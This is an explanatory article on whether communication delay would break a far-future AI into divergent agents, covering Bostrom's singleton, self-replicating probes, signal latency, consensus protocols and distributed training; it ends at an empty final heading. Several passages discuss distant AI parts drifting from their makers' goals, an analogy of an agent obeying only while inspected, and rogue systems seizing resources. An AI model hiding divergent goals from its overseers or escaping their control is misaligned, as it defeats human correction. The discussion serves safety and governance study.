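# Communication delay and distance as limits on a unified AI

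## What is a single AI, and why might distance break it up?

No signal travels faster than light, so when an AI runs on computers in many places, information about what one part has observed or decided reaches the others after a delay that grows with distance. The delay is a fraction of a second across a planet and years between neighbouring stars. For present systems, this is a network engineering problem. It becomes a larger question in writing about the far future, where people often suppose that a very capable AI could come to control one world and then spread to others. Such an AI might remain one agent, or distance might turn its parts into many agents with their own aims. Nobody has data on this, so the answers rest on a little physics, some simple models and a lot of argument from human history.

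A single AI can't be defined by counting machines, because it may run as many instances at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, points out that software can be copied without loss, including its memories. A single superintelligence, defined in the report as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, may therefore consist of millions of instances working in parallel. One possible form is a "super-collective" of nearly identical sub-agents that share knowledge continuously, even over large distances. Another is a market-like crowd of very different systems. The report leaves open which of these would come about, and it does not address how far apart the sub-agents can be before they can no longer share knowledge continuously.

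### The singleton

Much of the literature instead uses a political concept, the *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom wrote that this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

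A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could thwart its plans. Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with quite different goals, as a liberal democracy does now. A machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions that its inhabitants hardly notice. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would rather avoid.

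Bostrom had already separated the idea of a singleton from that of a single mind in *Singleton and programming* (1998), a message to an internet mailing list. He admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition, but wrote that the concept "does not imply a unity of mind". One mind might run the whole order, or many separate minds, including human ones, might make it up. He tied the concept to global efficiency, and gave the economist Robin Hanson's picture of a wasteful race to colonize space as an example of a future without a singleton. The simplest argument from distance therefore fails. A mind spread over light-years may well be unable to think as one, but it does not follow that it could not be a singleton.

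The 2005 definition is wider still. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those values and everyone who held them would be an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense and would make up a singleton, even if nobody gave orders. By this standard, parts of an AI scattered over a galaxy could form a singleton without ever being in touch, provided they all had the same goals. This arguably stretches the word, because shared values alone do not stop a part that abandons them, and the first of the two powers is the power to stop it. In a related example, a moral code that spreads because it favours those who follow it, Bostrom added the condition that monitoring and enforcement be feasible enough. That condition may not hold over interstellar distances.

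Bostrom's definition of a singleton also has a spatial limit. A government of the whole Earth does not qualify if alien civilizations or independent colonies in space lie within the planet's reach. Many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact. Distance is therefore a problem in a middle range, where a colony is too far away for the centre to supervise but near enough to return as a rival. A colony that stays within the common order does not count as independent, so the singleton remains intact.

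Nick Bostrom thought that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, citing the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. He also thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable because of surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. The historical trend occurred on a single planet, where messages became nearly instantaneous over the last century and a half.

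### Unity of thought, command and goal

A singleton does not need a single mind, and a scattered AI could be unified in three ways. It has *unity of thought* if its parts exchange information fast enough to reason as one mind, *unity of command* if they carry out decisions made at one centre, and *unity of goal* if they pursue the same ends, whether or not they are in contact.

A restaurant chain can lose one of these kinds of unity and keep another. The cooks in one kitchen talk constantly and get through a crowded evening almost as one mind. Cooks at two branches in different towns can't do that, but it hardly matters, because both branches take their menu and prices from head office. They have unity of command without unity of thought. If the phone lines fail for a month, no orders arrive, but a manager who cares about the business as the owners do will go on buying, hiring and cooking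 much as they would have wished. The common goal survives the loss of command. Another manager, who is saving up to open her own restaurant across the street, may follow every order while the inspectors keep coming. Her branch is still under command but no longer shares the owners' goal, and they may not find out until they lose contact with her.

As distance grows, unity of thought should fail first, because it needs many quick exchanges. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, argued that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it does not know the current situation. He therefore doubted that anyone would build minds the size of planets. But a large system may slow down instead of breaking up. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about planet-sized computers, describes a hierarchy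 of subsystems, each synchronized internally, that exchange messages on slower timescales and so form a unified larger system. The larger system would deliberate more slowly than its subsystems.

Unity of command tolerates more delay, since an order only has to arrive before it is out of date. Unity of goal needs no messages once the parts share the goal. *far coordination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on this by proposing that a civilization about to send out a colony ship put copies aboard with the same initial values and decision procedures as the originals, so that parent and colony can act alike without waiting to hear from each other. The weakness of this proposal is that the copies are only the same initially. They reach the same decision from the same information, but after the ship leaves they no longer have the same information.

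### The fragmentation argument

Several writers have given parts of the case that distance would end a singleton. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Signals between distant parts are slow compared with what happens at either end.
2. A distant part must therefore often act without waiting for instructions.
3. To act alone, it needs autonomy: judgement of its own and the means to carry it out.
4. Autonomous parts change, each in its own way.
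5. Parts that have changed come into conflict or competition.
6. No agency is then left that can prevent threats to its supremacy, and the singleton has ended.

The nearest thing to a full scholarly statement concerns alien civilizations. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) treats a culture as a product of coordination and collective action, which both become harder when messages are slow or nobody is near enough to use force. The overseas colonies of the European powers developed distinct cultures, and only costly military expeditions kept some of them under control. A single culture becomes impossible once light takes a substantial fraction of a lifetime to travel between settlements, or much longer than cultures take to evolve. The result is a "supercivilization", a set of separate civilizations that share features because of their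 common origin rather than any later coordination.

Physics limits how fast signals can travel, but that limit alone doesn't determine whether distance would break up an AI. *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the important quantity is the ratio of communication delay to speed of thought. Before modern communications, new ideas arose within local groups far faster than they could reach remote ones, so languages and cultures split. The essay concludes that minds running very much faster than ours would recreate that condition on Earth, making strong singletons unlikely or impossible. If this is right, the faster an AI thinks, the harder it is for that AI to stay unified over a given distance.

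Whether a distant part must act at once (step 2) depends on its circumstances. Commenters on the LessWrong essay objected that an AI whose goals involve the rest of the world can wait as long as a reply takes, and that impatience is a human trait. This seems correct for an outpost that mines an empty asteroid and wrong for one under attack. Where waiting would do too much harm, capable copies can be stationed in advance. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, explains that the distance between an agent's main computing elements caps its speed of response, and that copies placed near the action can respond sooner. The copies must still exchange messages to agree if they are to decide as one. Step 3 is thus hard to avoid, although the amount of autonomy remains a design choice, and a part as simple as a thermostat can act without instructions and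 raise no concern about its loyalty.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. It rests largely on human cases, namely the European colonies, the splitting of languages and the Roman Empire. Henson thinks the empire broke up partly because its communications failed, though he is not sure how such examples apply to the minds he is discussing. People die, teach their children imperfectly and cannot compare themselves with a stored original, whereas software can. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, expected that error-correcting codes and cryptography could reduce copying errors to negligible levels. He was much less confident about growth, enhancement and learning, whose combined effects even an advanced form of life might fail to predict. Step 4 is therefore a conjecture by analogy, weak for a part that only repeats a fixed program and much stronger for one that has to learn about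 a place its makers never saw.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. Bostrom's singleton can contain agents with different goals, and distance protects a colony's neighbours as well as the colony itself. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to govern settled space, grants that if space favours the defender, each star could govern itself without much fear of conquest. It warns instead that a single rogue system might race to seize unclaimed resources, create suffering on an enormous scale, or set off a physical catastrophe that spreads at the speed of light. Among billions of galaxies that drift apart culturally, it calls some such failure "a statistical inevitability". That inference depends on step 4, because it assumes that every system has some chance of going wrong and that this chance does not shrink fast enough as the number of systems grows.

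Even conflict would end the singleton only if no one there could suppress it. Forethought accepts that a distant capital could not, because nearby galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years. It proposes putting a superintelligent enforcer aboard every departing probe, so that the power to stop threats is present when the colony begins. Bostrom, in a footnote to his 2004 paper, called the difficulty "at root a technical problem" and suggested that a singleton give all its colonizers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their offspring. Both proposals leave the first three steps in place and challenge only the last. A singleton of this kind would have no unity of thought across the stars and little unity of command, so its unity would depend almost entirely on its goal staying the same.

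### Self-replicating probes

Many of these arguments are about one kind of distant part, the self-replicating probe. This is a spacecraft that arrives at a star, mines raw material from bodies such as comets or asteroids, builds copies of itself and sends them on. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who developed the first mathematical models of self-replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Michael Arbib with the first suggestion in the scientific literature, in 1974, that such machines could explore the stars. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, sketched a design with a generation time of about a thousand years, assuming a roughly tenfold improvement in the space and manufacturing technology of his day. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar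 System* (2025) puts large probes of this sort within immediate human capacities, though nobody has built one.

Self-replicating probes are attractive because their numbers can grow so quickly. If every probe makes two more, the thirty-seventh generation outnumbers the hundred billion or so stars of the Galaxy, and the spread continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Researchers have repeatedly argued that such probes could fill the Galaxy in far less time than it has existed. Some infer from the apparent absence of probes here that no technologically advanced species ever arose in the Galaxy before us, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends this inference to other galaxies. Much of the modelling comes from this debate about aliens, in which researchers seldom asked whether an AI could keep control of its own probes. The 2026 paper also warns against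 confusing a biological species' gradual settlement of inviting worlds with the indifferent, machine-like expansion of probes, which is a reason to be careful with analogies from European colonies.

A self-replicating probe is the hard case for keeping an AI unified. It must wait years for any reply, it has to be capable enough to rebuild itself from rock, and something could change each time it is copied. The physicist Frank Tipler, whose 1980 argument about the absence of aliens made such probes famous, thought they would be easy to keep up to date. In a passage that appears in *More Recent Developments*, a book chapter on the history of self-replicating machines, he wrote that a von Neumann machine cannot become obsolete, because its makers can instruct it by radio to build the latest devices once it reaches its star. This assumes that the probe will still accept their instructions, perhaps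 thousands of years and many rounds of copying after launch.

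## How long do signals take compared with the speed of an AI's thought?

The radio instructions that Tipler wanted to send to his probes would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) puts Proxima Centauri at 4.25 light-years, so a reply would arrive 8.5 years after the instructions were sent. The table gives the *latency*, the time a signal takes to get from sender to receiver, for eight paths, first in ordinary time and then as it would seem to two minds that think faster than a human. The first two rows allow for light travelling through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

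| Path | One-way delay | For a mind 1,000 times human speed | For a mind 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a data centre (200 m of fibre) | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond | 1 second |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km of fibre) | 0.1 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | 28 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes | 15 days |
| Earth to Mars, nearest | 3 minutes | 2 days | 6 years |
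| Earth to Mars, farthest | 22 minutes | 15 days | 42 years |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 4,250 years | 4.25 million years |
| Across the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 100 million years | 100 billion years |
| Milky Way to the Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 2.5 billion years | 2.5 trillion years |

### Subjective delay

The last two columns show the *subjective delay*, which is the latency multiplied by how many times faster than a human the waiting mind thinks. For a mind k times as fast as ours, at a distance d from the sender, the subjective delay is kd/c, where c is the speed of light. A person on the phone to the other side of the world barely notices a delay of a tenth of a second. For a mind running a million times faster, the same delay lasts 100,000 subjective seconds, or about 28 hours, and a reply takes as long again.

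Physics determines the delays in ordinary time, but the factor of a million is a guess. The LessWrong essay on subjective relativity gives a reason for it. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a second of human thought is at most about a thousand steps long. A chip that did the same work in a thousand cycles, at a billion cycles per second, would do a million seconds of thought every second. Nobody has built a mind that works this way. An AI may also be very quick at some kinds of thinking and slow at others, in which case no single value of k describes it.

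### How far away can an answer come from?

Suppose an AI needs an answer within a time t. If the question and answer each travel a distance r at the speed of light c, the round trip takes 2r/c, so the largest possible radius is r = ct/2 when the far end answers instantly. If the far end needs a time p to work out the answer, the radius falls to c(t − p)/2, and sending the messages through fibre reduces it by another third.

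A signal travelling at the speed of light can go out and back in a microsecond over a distance of up to 150 metres, and in a millisecond over up to 150 kilometres. In a tenth of a second the limit is 15,000 kilometres, a little more than the diameter of the Earth. In one second it is 150,000 kilometres, less than halfway to the Moon. An hour is enough for a round trip to Mars at any point in its orbit, but not to Jupiter. A day is enough to reach far beyond Neptune and return, but a round trip to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, which by November 2026 was 172 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, takes about two days. The limit for a year is half a light-year, and no other star is that close. For a century it is 50 light-years, and a sphere of that radius is about a thousandth as wide as the Galaxy.

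The delay that matters to a fast mind may be the one measured in its own subjective time. If a mind runs k times faster than ours and will wait a subjective time T for an answer, it can consult only what lies within a distance of cT/2k, where c is the speed of light, so doubling its speed halves that distance. For a mind a million times faster than ours, the limit is 150 metres if it waits a subjective second, about 13,000 kilometres if it waits a subjective day, and twelve times the distance to the Moon if it waits a subjective year. A mind only a thousand times faster than ours could get an answer from Neptune in about a year of its own time, while the faster mind would wait more than nine centuries.

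### Does faster thought isolate a mind?

The LessWrong essay calculates the ratio of communication delay to speed of thought by taking the basic time step of human thought to be about a millisecond. The ratio was above a billion when messages took months to cross a continent and cultures drifted apart. Modern networks, whose worldwide delays the essay put at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds in 2011, have brought it down to a few hundred, and cultures seem to have begun converging again. Minds a million times faster on the same network would raise the ratio to about a hundred million, which the essay compares with the Roman Empire and with America before the Civil War. At a billion times human speed, the ratio approaches a hundred billion, as in prehistory. The essay's doubts about strong singletons, which extend to global governments and modern markets, apply at roughly this speed.

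Those two cases are far apart. Rome ruled its provinces for centuries, so by the essay's analogy a planet of minds running a million times faster than human ones could still have a central government, though a slow one by their standards. The analogy also assumes, as conjecture, that fast software minds would develop new customs and loyalties as human groups do, only proportionally faster.

The essay relies less on history for its claim about single minds. At a billion times human speed, light travels only 30 centimetres per subjective second (the essay mistakenly gives 300). The essay estimates that the core of such a mind would have to be no larger than a desktop computer to reach decisions from one body of knowledge. With the corrected figure, the core would probably have to be smaller. More distant hardware could serve as a slower store of knowledge.

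A commenter on the essay said this already happens in electronic markets. Trading machines decide so quickly that they cannot usefully communicate with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because the local state of the market changes before news of it arrives. By the formula above, a radius of three kilometres corresponds to a reply time of 20 microseconds. The commenter also said that repeating a computation locally is becoming more efficient than sending for its result. The commenter gave no measurements, but the mechanism is sound. However, the delay isolates the machines only for their fastest decisions. Exchanges in different cities still settle on much the same price for the same share, because that process takes far longer than 20 microseconds.

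Some commenters objected that an AI can wait, and that it will do so if the result is worth the wait. An AI that gains a planet's worth of material by sending a probe has the same reason to send it however long the trip feels, and a mind that thinks a million times faster may also live through a million times more subjective years. One commenter suggested that an AI's concern for the future would depend on its expected lifetime and on how far ahead it can plan, and the essay's author largely agreed. A mind can also slow down. Another commenter wrote that someone bored with watching a bullet cross the room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds.

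These replies show that impatience need not keep an AI at home. They are weaker against the argument about divergence, which depends on how much changes at each end between messages. A patient AI that keeps thinking while it waits will still have new ideas that its distant parts have not received. If it sleeps instead, it experiences no delay, but the far end keeps changing unless that end sleeps too. An AI could in principle slow all its parts together and so keep them in step over a larger distance, but all of them would then react slowly to anything outside that has not slowed down, such as a rival or a failing reactor.

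### Latency and bandwidth

A link can be slow in two ways. *Latency* is the time before a message begins to arrive, and *bandwidth* is the amount of data that arrives per second after that. A cargo ship full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of weeks. The faster an AI thinks, the longer the latency seems to it and the less data it receives per subjective second. If it thinks a million times faster than a human, a connection of a billion bits per second delivers only a thousand bits per subjective second.

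Better equipment can raise the bandwidth between stars, but it can't reduce the latency below the distance divided by the speed of light. Bailer-Jones estimates the strength of an interstellar signal with the Friis transmission equation, which holds to within a numerical factor:

received power = P × A × B / (λ²r²)

Here P is the transmitter's power, A and B are the areas of the transmitting and receiving dishes or mirrors, λ is the wavelength and r is the distance. Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. Switching from radio at 3.6 centimetres to a laser at one micrometre, with mirrors of the same size, multiplies the received power by more than a billion, which is why designers of interstellar links favour lasers.

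A 10-watt laser at Proxima Centauri with a one-metre mirror would deliver only about two photons per second to a 10-metre telescope on Earth. A four-metre mirror and a hundred such telescopes would raise that to about 3,100. Laboratory experiments have encoded 10 to 20 bits in a single photon. At 10 bits per photon, the larger link would carry about 31,000 bits per second. The star's glare would reduce that rate, as would error correction, which adds redundant data so the receiver can repair damage.

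Most published designs are for very small probes and promise lower data rates. Parkin (2020), in *A Starshot Communication Downlink*, calculated 260 to 1,500 bits per second from a 100-watt laser to a 30-metre telescope. This roughly agrees with Hippke (2017), in *Interstellar communication. I. Maximized data rate for lightweight space-probes*, who expected on the order of one bit per second per watt with a one-metre transmitter and a 39-metre telescope. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) gives 900 bits per second, or about 3.4 gigabytes a year, for a swarm of tiny craft at Proxima. The fastest design in Bailer-Jones's survey, published by the physicist Philip Lubin in 2016, would carry 390 million bits per second, enough for video, using a 30-metre transmitter and a receiving array equivalent to a telescope 10 kilometres across.

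The range of data rates matters a great deal if the message is a mind. The LessWrong essay assumes a mind takes up 10¹⁴ bytes, which is only a rough guess. Lubin's link would send that much in 24 days, while Parkin's slowest rate would need almost 100,000 years. An AI that had already settled both stars could presumably build large transmitters at each, so Lubin's rate is the better guide to what it could achieve. It might even manage a link between galaxies. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) considers a pair of 100-metre telescopes with a gigawatt of power, which could still send a thousand bits per second over about 33 million light-years. By the inverse-square law, the same pair could send more than 100,000 bits per second to Andromeda.

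A scattered AI could therefore send its distant parts whole libraries, new designs or complete copies of itself, and still be unable to hold a conversation with them. If a receiver at Proxima asked for a garbled passage to be repeated, the repeat would arrive 8.5 years later. For this reason, Bailer-Jones considers it essential to spread the redundancy in a transmission over long periods, so that the receiver can fill gaps without asking for a repeat. With enough bandwidth, the centre could regularly reinforce the goals its parts share, but this would do very little to help them think as a single mind.

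### The cosmic event horizon

Over still larger distances, a signal may never arrive. The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up because of what cosmologists call dark energy. Light sent towards a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that widens as it travels. Beyond a distance called the *cosmic event horizon*, the gap widens too quickly for the light ever to cross it.

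One can calculate it by counting each stretch of the journey at its present length. If a(t) is the factor by which space will have stretched by time t, light covers c/a(t) of today's distance per unit of time. Adding this up over the whole future gives the farthest galaxy it can reach:

D = c ∫ dt/a(t), from now to the infinite future

If a(t) grows exponentially, this sum is finite even over infinite time. In the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy has a constant density, cosmological distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the horizon is now 16.5 billion light-years away. Some 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, and about three leave each year.

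A reply has to travel back through the same expanding space, so it can come only from within half the distance to the horizon, or 8.2 billion light-years. Ord counts about two billion galaxies in that range. The limit is tighter for slower probes. A probe that maintains half the speed of light and then reports by radio can do so from at most a third of the way to the horizon, or 5.5 billion light-years.

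The horizon is farther away than the distance at which galaxies recede from us at the speed of light, about 14.4 billion light-years, though the two are easily confused. Signals can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance because the light may eventually catch up with them. Seeing a galaxy doesn't mean that anyone can contact it. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, explains that we see many galaxies beyond the horizon by light that left them billions of years ago, but will never see them as they are today.

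The expansion of the universe will not separate the Milky Way from Andromeda, because both belong to the Local Group, 55 galaxies held together by gravity. Ord estimates that the Local Group will lose contact with everything outside it in roughly 150 billion years, and that other groups will become isolated at about the same time. Before then, neighbouring groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies. Afterwards, a centre could not correct or restrain an outpost in another group, nor could the outpost return to threaten it.

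This horizon, unlike the speed of light, depends on a forecast about dark energy, and that forecast has become less certain. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) cites evidence from combined galaxy, supernova and background-radiation data that dark energy changes over time, with a significance of up to 4.2 standard deviations, but it also cites researchers who find no such evidence. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reports 2.8 or 3.2 standard deviations in its baseline model, depending on the supernova sample. Physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. The expansion is still accelerating, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, June 2026), but *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, November 2026) describes hints of a remote possibility that the expansion will one day reverse.

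A modest change in dark energy would leave the horizon in place. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 in the standard model. Ord explains that if w is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. If w were between −1/3 and 0, there would be no horizon, and light could eventually reach any galaxy. If w were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Even without a horizon, distant galaxies would be hard to govern, because a reply from a galaxy now a billion light-years away would still take more than two billion years.

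## Can one AI act as a single system across a planet?

A signal takes only about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, and companies have long run software over such distances. A bank can keep its accounts in data centres on several continents and still appear to each customer as one machine. An AI is also software, so the methods banks use are a good guide to how an AI spread across a planet might act as a single system.

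### A majority vote among five servers

Many of these systems are *replicated state machines*. Every server starts with the same data and carries out the same commands in the same order, so they all end up in the same state. Agreeing on the order is hard when messages arrive late and machines break, so engineers use a *consensus protocol*. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, a protocol in which the servers elect a leader to manage a numbered list of commands, called the log.

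Suppose an AI keeps five such servers, in the eastern United States, western Europe, Brazil, Japan and South Africa, and the American one is the leader. A decision then goes through these steps:

1. The leader receives a command, such as "give the spare power to the Brazilian site", and adds it to its log.
2. It sends the new entry to the other four servers.
3. Each of them checks that its log matches the leader's up to that point, stores the entry and replies.
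4. After two replies, three of the five servers hold the entry. That is a majority, so the leader treats the command as final and carries it out.
5. The leader's next message tells the others that the command is final, and they carry it out too.

The leader doesn't have to wait for the two slowest servers. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* gives median round-trip times between the company's data centres for June 2025. A round trip from the eastern United States took 86 milliseconds to western Europe, 119 to Brazil, 165 to Japan and 219 to South Africa. The second reply, from Brazil, completes the majority, so each decision takes about 119 milliseconds. If the leader sends its next message at once, all five servers will have carried out the command within a quarter of a second. A leader in Japan would wait 236 milliseconds for its second reply.

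Each decision takes 119 milliseconds, so the AI could make only eight per second if each depended on the result of the one before. It could make far more independent decisions, because one message can carry many log entries. The delay therefore limits long chains of reasoning much more than it limits the number of orders the AI can give. A language model that writes 100 *tokens* (word fragments) per second would produce about twelve in the time one vote takes. To a mind a million times faster than a human's, the same vote would seem to last 33 hours.

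Raft needs a majority because any two majorities of the same group have at least one member in common. Rutgers University's *Raft distributed consensus* gives the example of five machines, three of which crash while the other two carry on. If those two then crash and two of the others come back, the system is running again but has no record of what happened in between. Requiring three of the five to take part prevents this. The majority rule also lets the group replace a failed leader. When the other servers stop receiving messages from the leader, one of them asks for votes. Each server refuses to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own, so a candidate that wins a majority must hold every command that was already final. Such a system therefore has no fixed centre, and with five sites it can survive the loss of any two, including the leader's.

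This protocol provides unity of command. The servers confirm that they have stored an order, but they don't evaluate whether it is a good one. Ongaro and Ousterhout assume that a faulty server stops running, so Raft offers no protection against a server that sends false information about its log. It can keep the parts of an AI in step only if they are already loyal.

### The CAP theorem

A broken cable is a different problem from a slow one. The computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 that a distributed system faces a trade-off between consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which became known by its initials as the CAP theorem. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) traces the same trade-off back to work in the 1970s. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, who had earlier turned Brewer's proposal into a proved theorem, define the terms for a simple service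 that stores a value which clients can read or change:

- *Consistency* means that the service behaves as if one central server handled all requests one at a time.
- *Availability* means that every request eventually gets a response.
- A *partition* is a failure that splits the servers into groups whose messages to each other are lost.

The CAP theorem is that a networked service cannot guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition, when failures stop some of its machines from communicating with others.

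The proof is short. Suppose a partition cuts off the server in Japan, and a client there asks for the current value. Someone in America may have just changed that value, but no message gets through, so the server cannot detect whether it changed, however long it waits. It can answer and risk giving the wrong value, or refuse to answer until the link is back and so be unavailable. Raft takes the second option. If the servers in Japan and South Africa lose contact with the other three, those three can keep making decisions, but the cut-off pair can make none that bind the whole system.

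This theorem applies to a stored value that can change, not to goals. Two halves of an AI that lose contact can keep the same goals, but neither can spend the last of a shared budget and be sure the other hasn't already spent it. Gilbert and Lynch also exclude what they call trivial services, which need no coordination, such as one that returns the first 100 decimal places of π. Any number of servers can do this without exchanging messages. The same is true of any part of an AI's work that doesn't depend on recent events elsewhere.

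A long delay is not in itself a partition. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no protocol can guarantee that the rest will ever agree, because they can't tell a slow machine from a crashed one. But Gilbert and Lynch explain that when messages always arrive within a known time and all the clocks agree, the machines can reach agreement in f + 1 rounds of messages even if up to f of them crash. The delay due to the speed of light has a known limit, so it slows agreement without making it impossible.

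*Proving PACELC* discusses the computer scientist Daniel Abadi's extension of the theorem, which adds that a system has to trade consistency against latency even when the network is working. A server can answer at once and risk giving an old value, or check with the others first and answer slowly. Gilbert and Lynch point out that designers can make this choice separately for each part of a system. A planetary AI might require a majority vote before it launches a spacecraft or changes its own goals, but let each site run its own cooling pumps. It could also divide its budget in advance, so that each site can spend its share during a partition without risk of overspending the total.

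### Training one model at several sites

So far the shared state has been a short list of commands, but a neural network's state is its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The usual way of training changes all of them at every step. In *data-parallel training*, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through different examples. Each group calculates a *gradient*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Once the slowest group has finished, the groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy.

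AI training works best in a single building, but the largest runs no longer fit in one. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join such clusters across regions. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. About 99% of messages take at most 40 microseconds within a building and at most 85 microseconds between buildings.

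Meta handles the longer delay by arranging the work according to how much data the chips need to exchange. Chips that share the work of a single layer of the network exchange data constantly, so they stay in the same zone of a building. Different zones can hold different layers and pass results from one to the next. Only the averaging of gradients requires traffic between buildings, which makes up 11.3% of all traffic and can overlap with other calculations. Li and colleagues expect future runs to join regions more than 200 kilometres apart, with delays of up to several milliseconds, and have built a test network with as much as 500 kilometres of coiled fibre. They consider only methods that keep the training mathematically exact, so there is still one model at every step.

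Other researchers have given up that exactness in return for much greater distances. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site receives the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which shows how far and in what direction its copy has moved.
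4. The sites average these differences.
5. They treat the average as if it were a gradient and use it to update the original weights. The update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones, which works much better than simply averaging the copies.
6. Every site takes the updated weights and goes back to step 2.

If M sites train, and θₘ(t) stands for the weights at site m after step t, the average in step 4 is

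Δ = (1/M) × Σ [θₘ(t − H) − θₘ(t)]

Since the sites communicate once every H steps, they send H times less data. Verda's *Datacenter-as-a-Computer (DaaC) and the Path to Global-DaaC for LLM Training* describes the original experiments, in which eight workers communicated 500 times less than fully synchronized ones and did about as well. A 2025 version called Streaming DiLoCo split the weights into fragments and sent them at different times, so the link never had to carry the whole model at once. Sites could also keep training while a fragment was being sent.

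Both versions still made every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, and used the CAP theorem to explain why. Ordinary training requires consistency, meaning that every chip has the same weights, so it stops when something breaks. They chose availability instead, so each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its weights to a central program. Once fragments have arrived from a minimum number of sites, the program merges them and sends back the result. If a site fails, the others continue, and the failed site catches up later.

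The loss in quality was small. With eight groups of chips and no failures, a model of 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. Results were also similar with 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, while a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue spent 58%.

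Between mergers, the sites hold slightly different models, and combining them into one good model takes some care. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion weights on two generations of chips running at different speeds. When the central program accepted each update as soon as a site sent it, it usually merged them one at a time, and the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting briefly for updates from other sites raised it to 37.0%.

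*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the same work, describes training a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections can handle, and training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In simulations of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

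Sites can also train a model together without a central program. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement with gossip, in which sites mix their weights with one another's and small differences remain. In tests on models of up to a billion weights, it made better use of the chips than the original method, and the models learned about as well or slightly worse.

None of these runs combined very large scale with very long distance. Meta's spanned buildings, and DeepMind's spanned a country but trained a model that was small by current standards. Delay is unlikely to prevent a planetary run, and is less of an obstacle than bandwidth and reliability. DeepMind's system allows each exchange to take as long as two training steps. If a step takes a few seconds, that allowance is many times longer than the 393 milliseconds Microsoft measured for a round trip between New Zealand and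 South Africa, one of its slowest routes.

Putting some of the AI's chips in orbit wouldn't change these delays much. A radio signal takes 1.7 milliseconds to reach a satellite 500 kilometres overhead, less time than a signal takes to reach most data centres on other continents. A round trip to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres up, takes 0.24 seconds, about as long as one between the eastern United States and South Africa.

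### Many copies of a finished model

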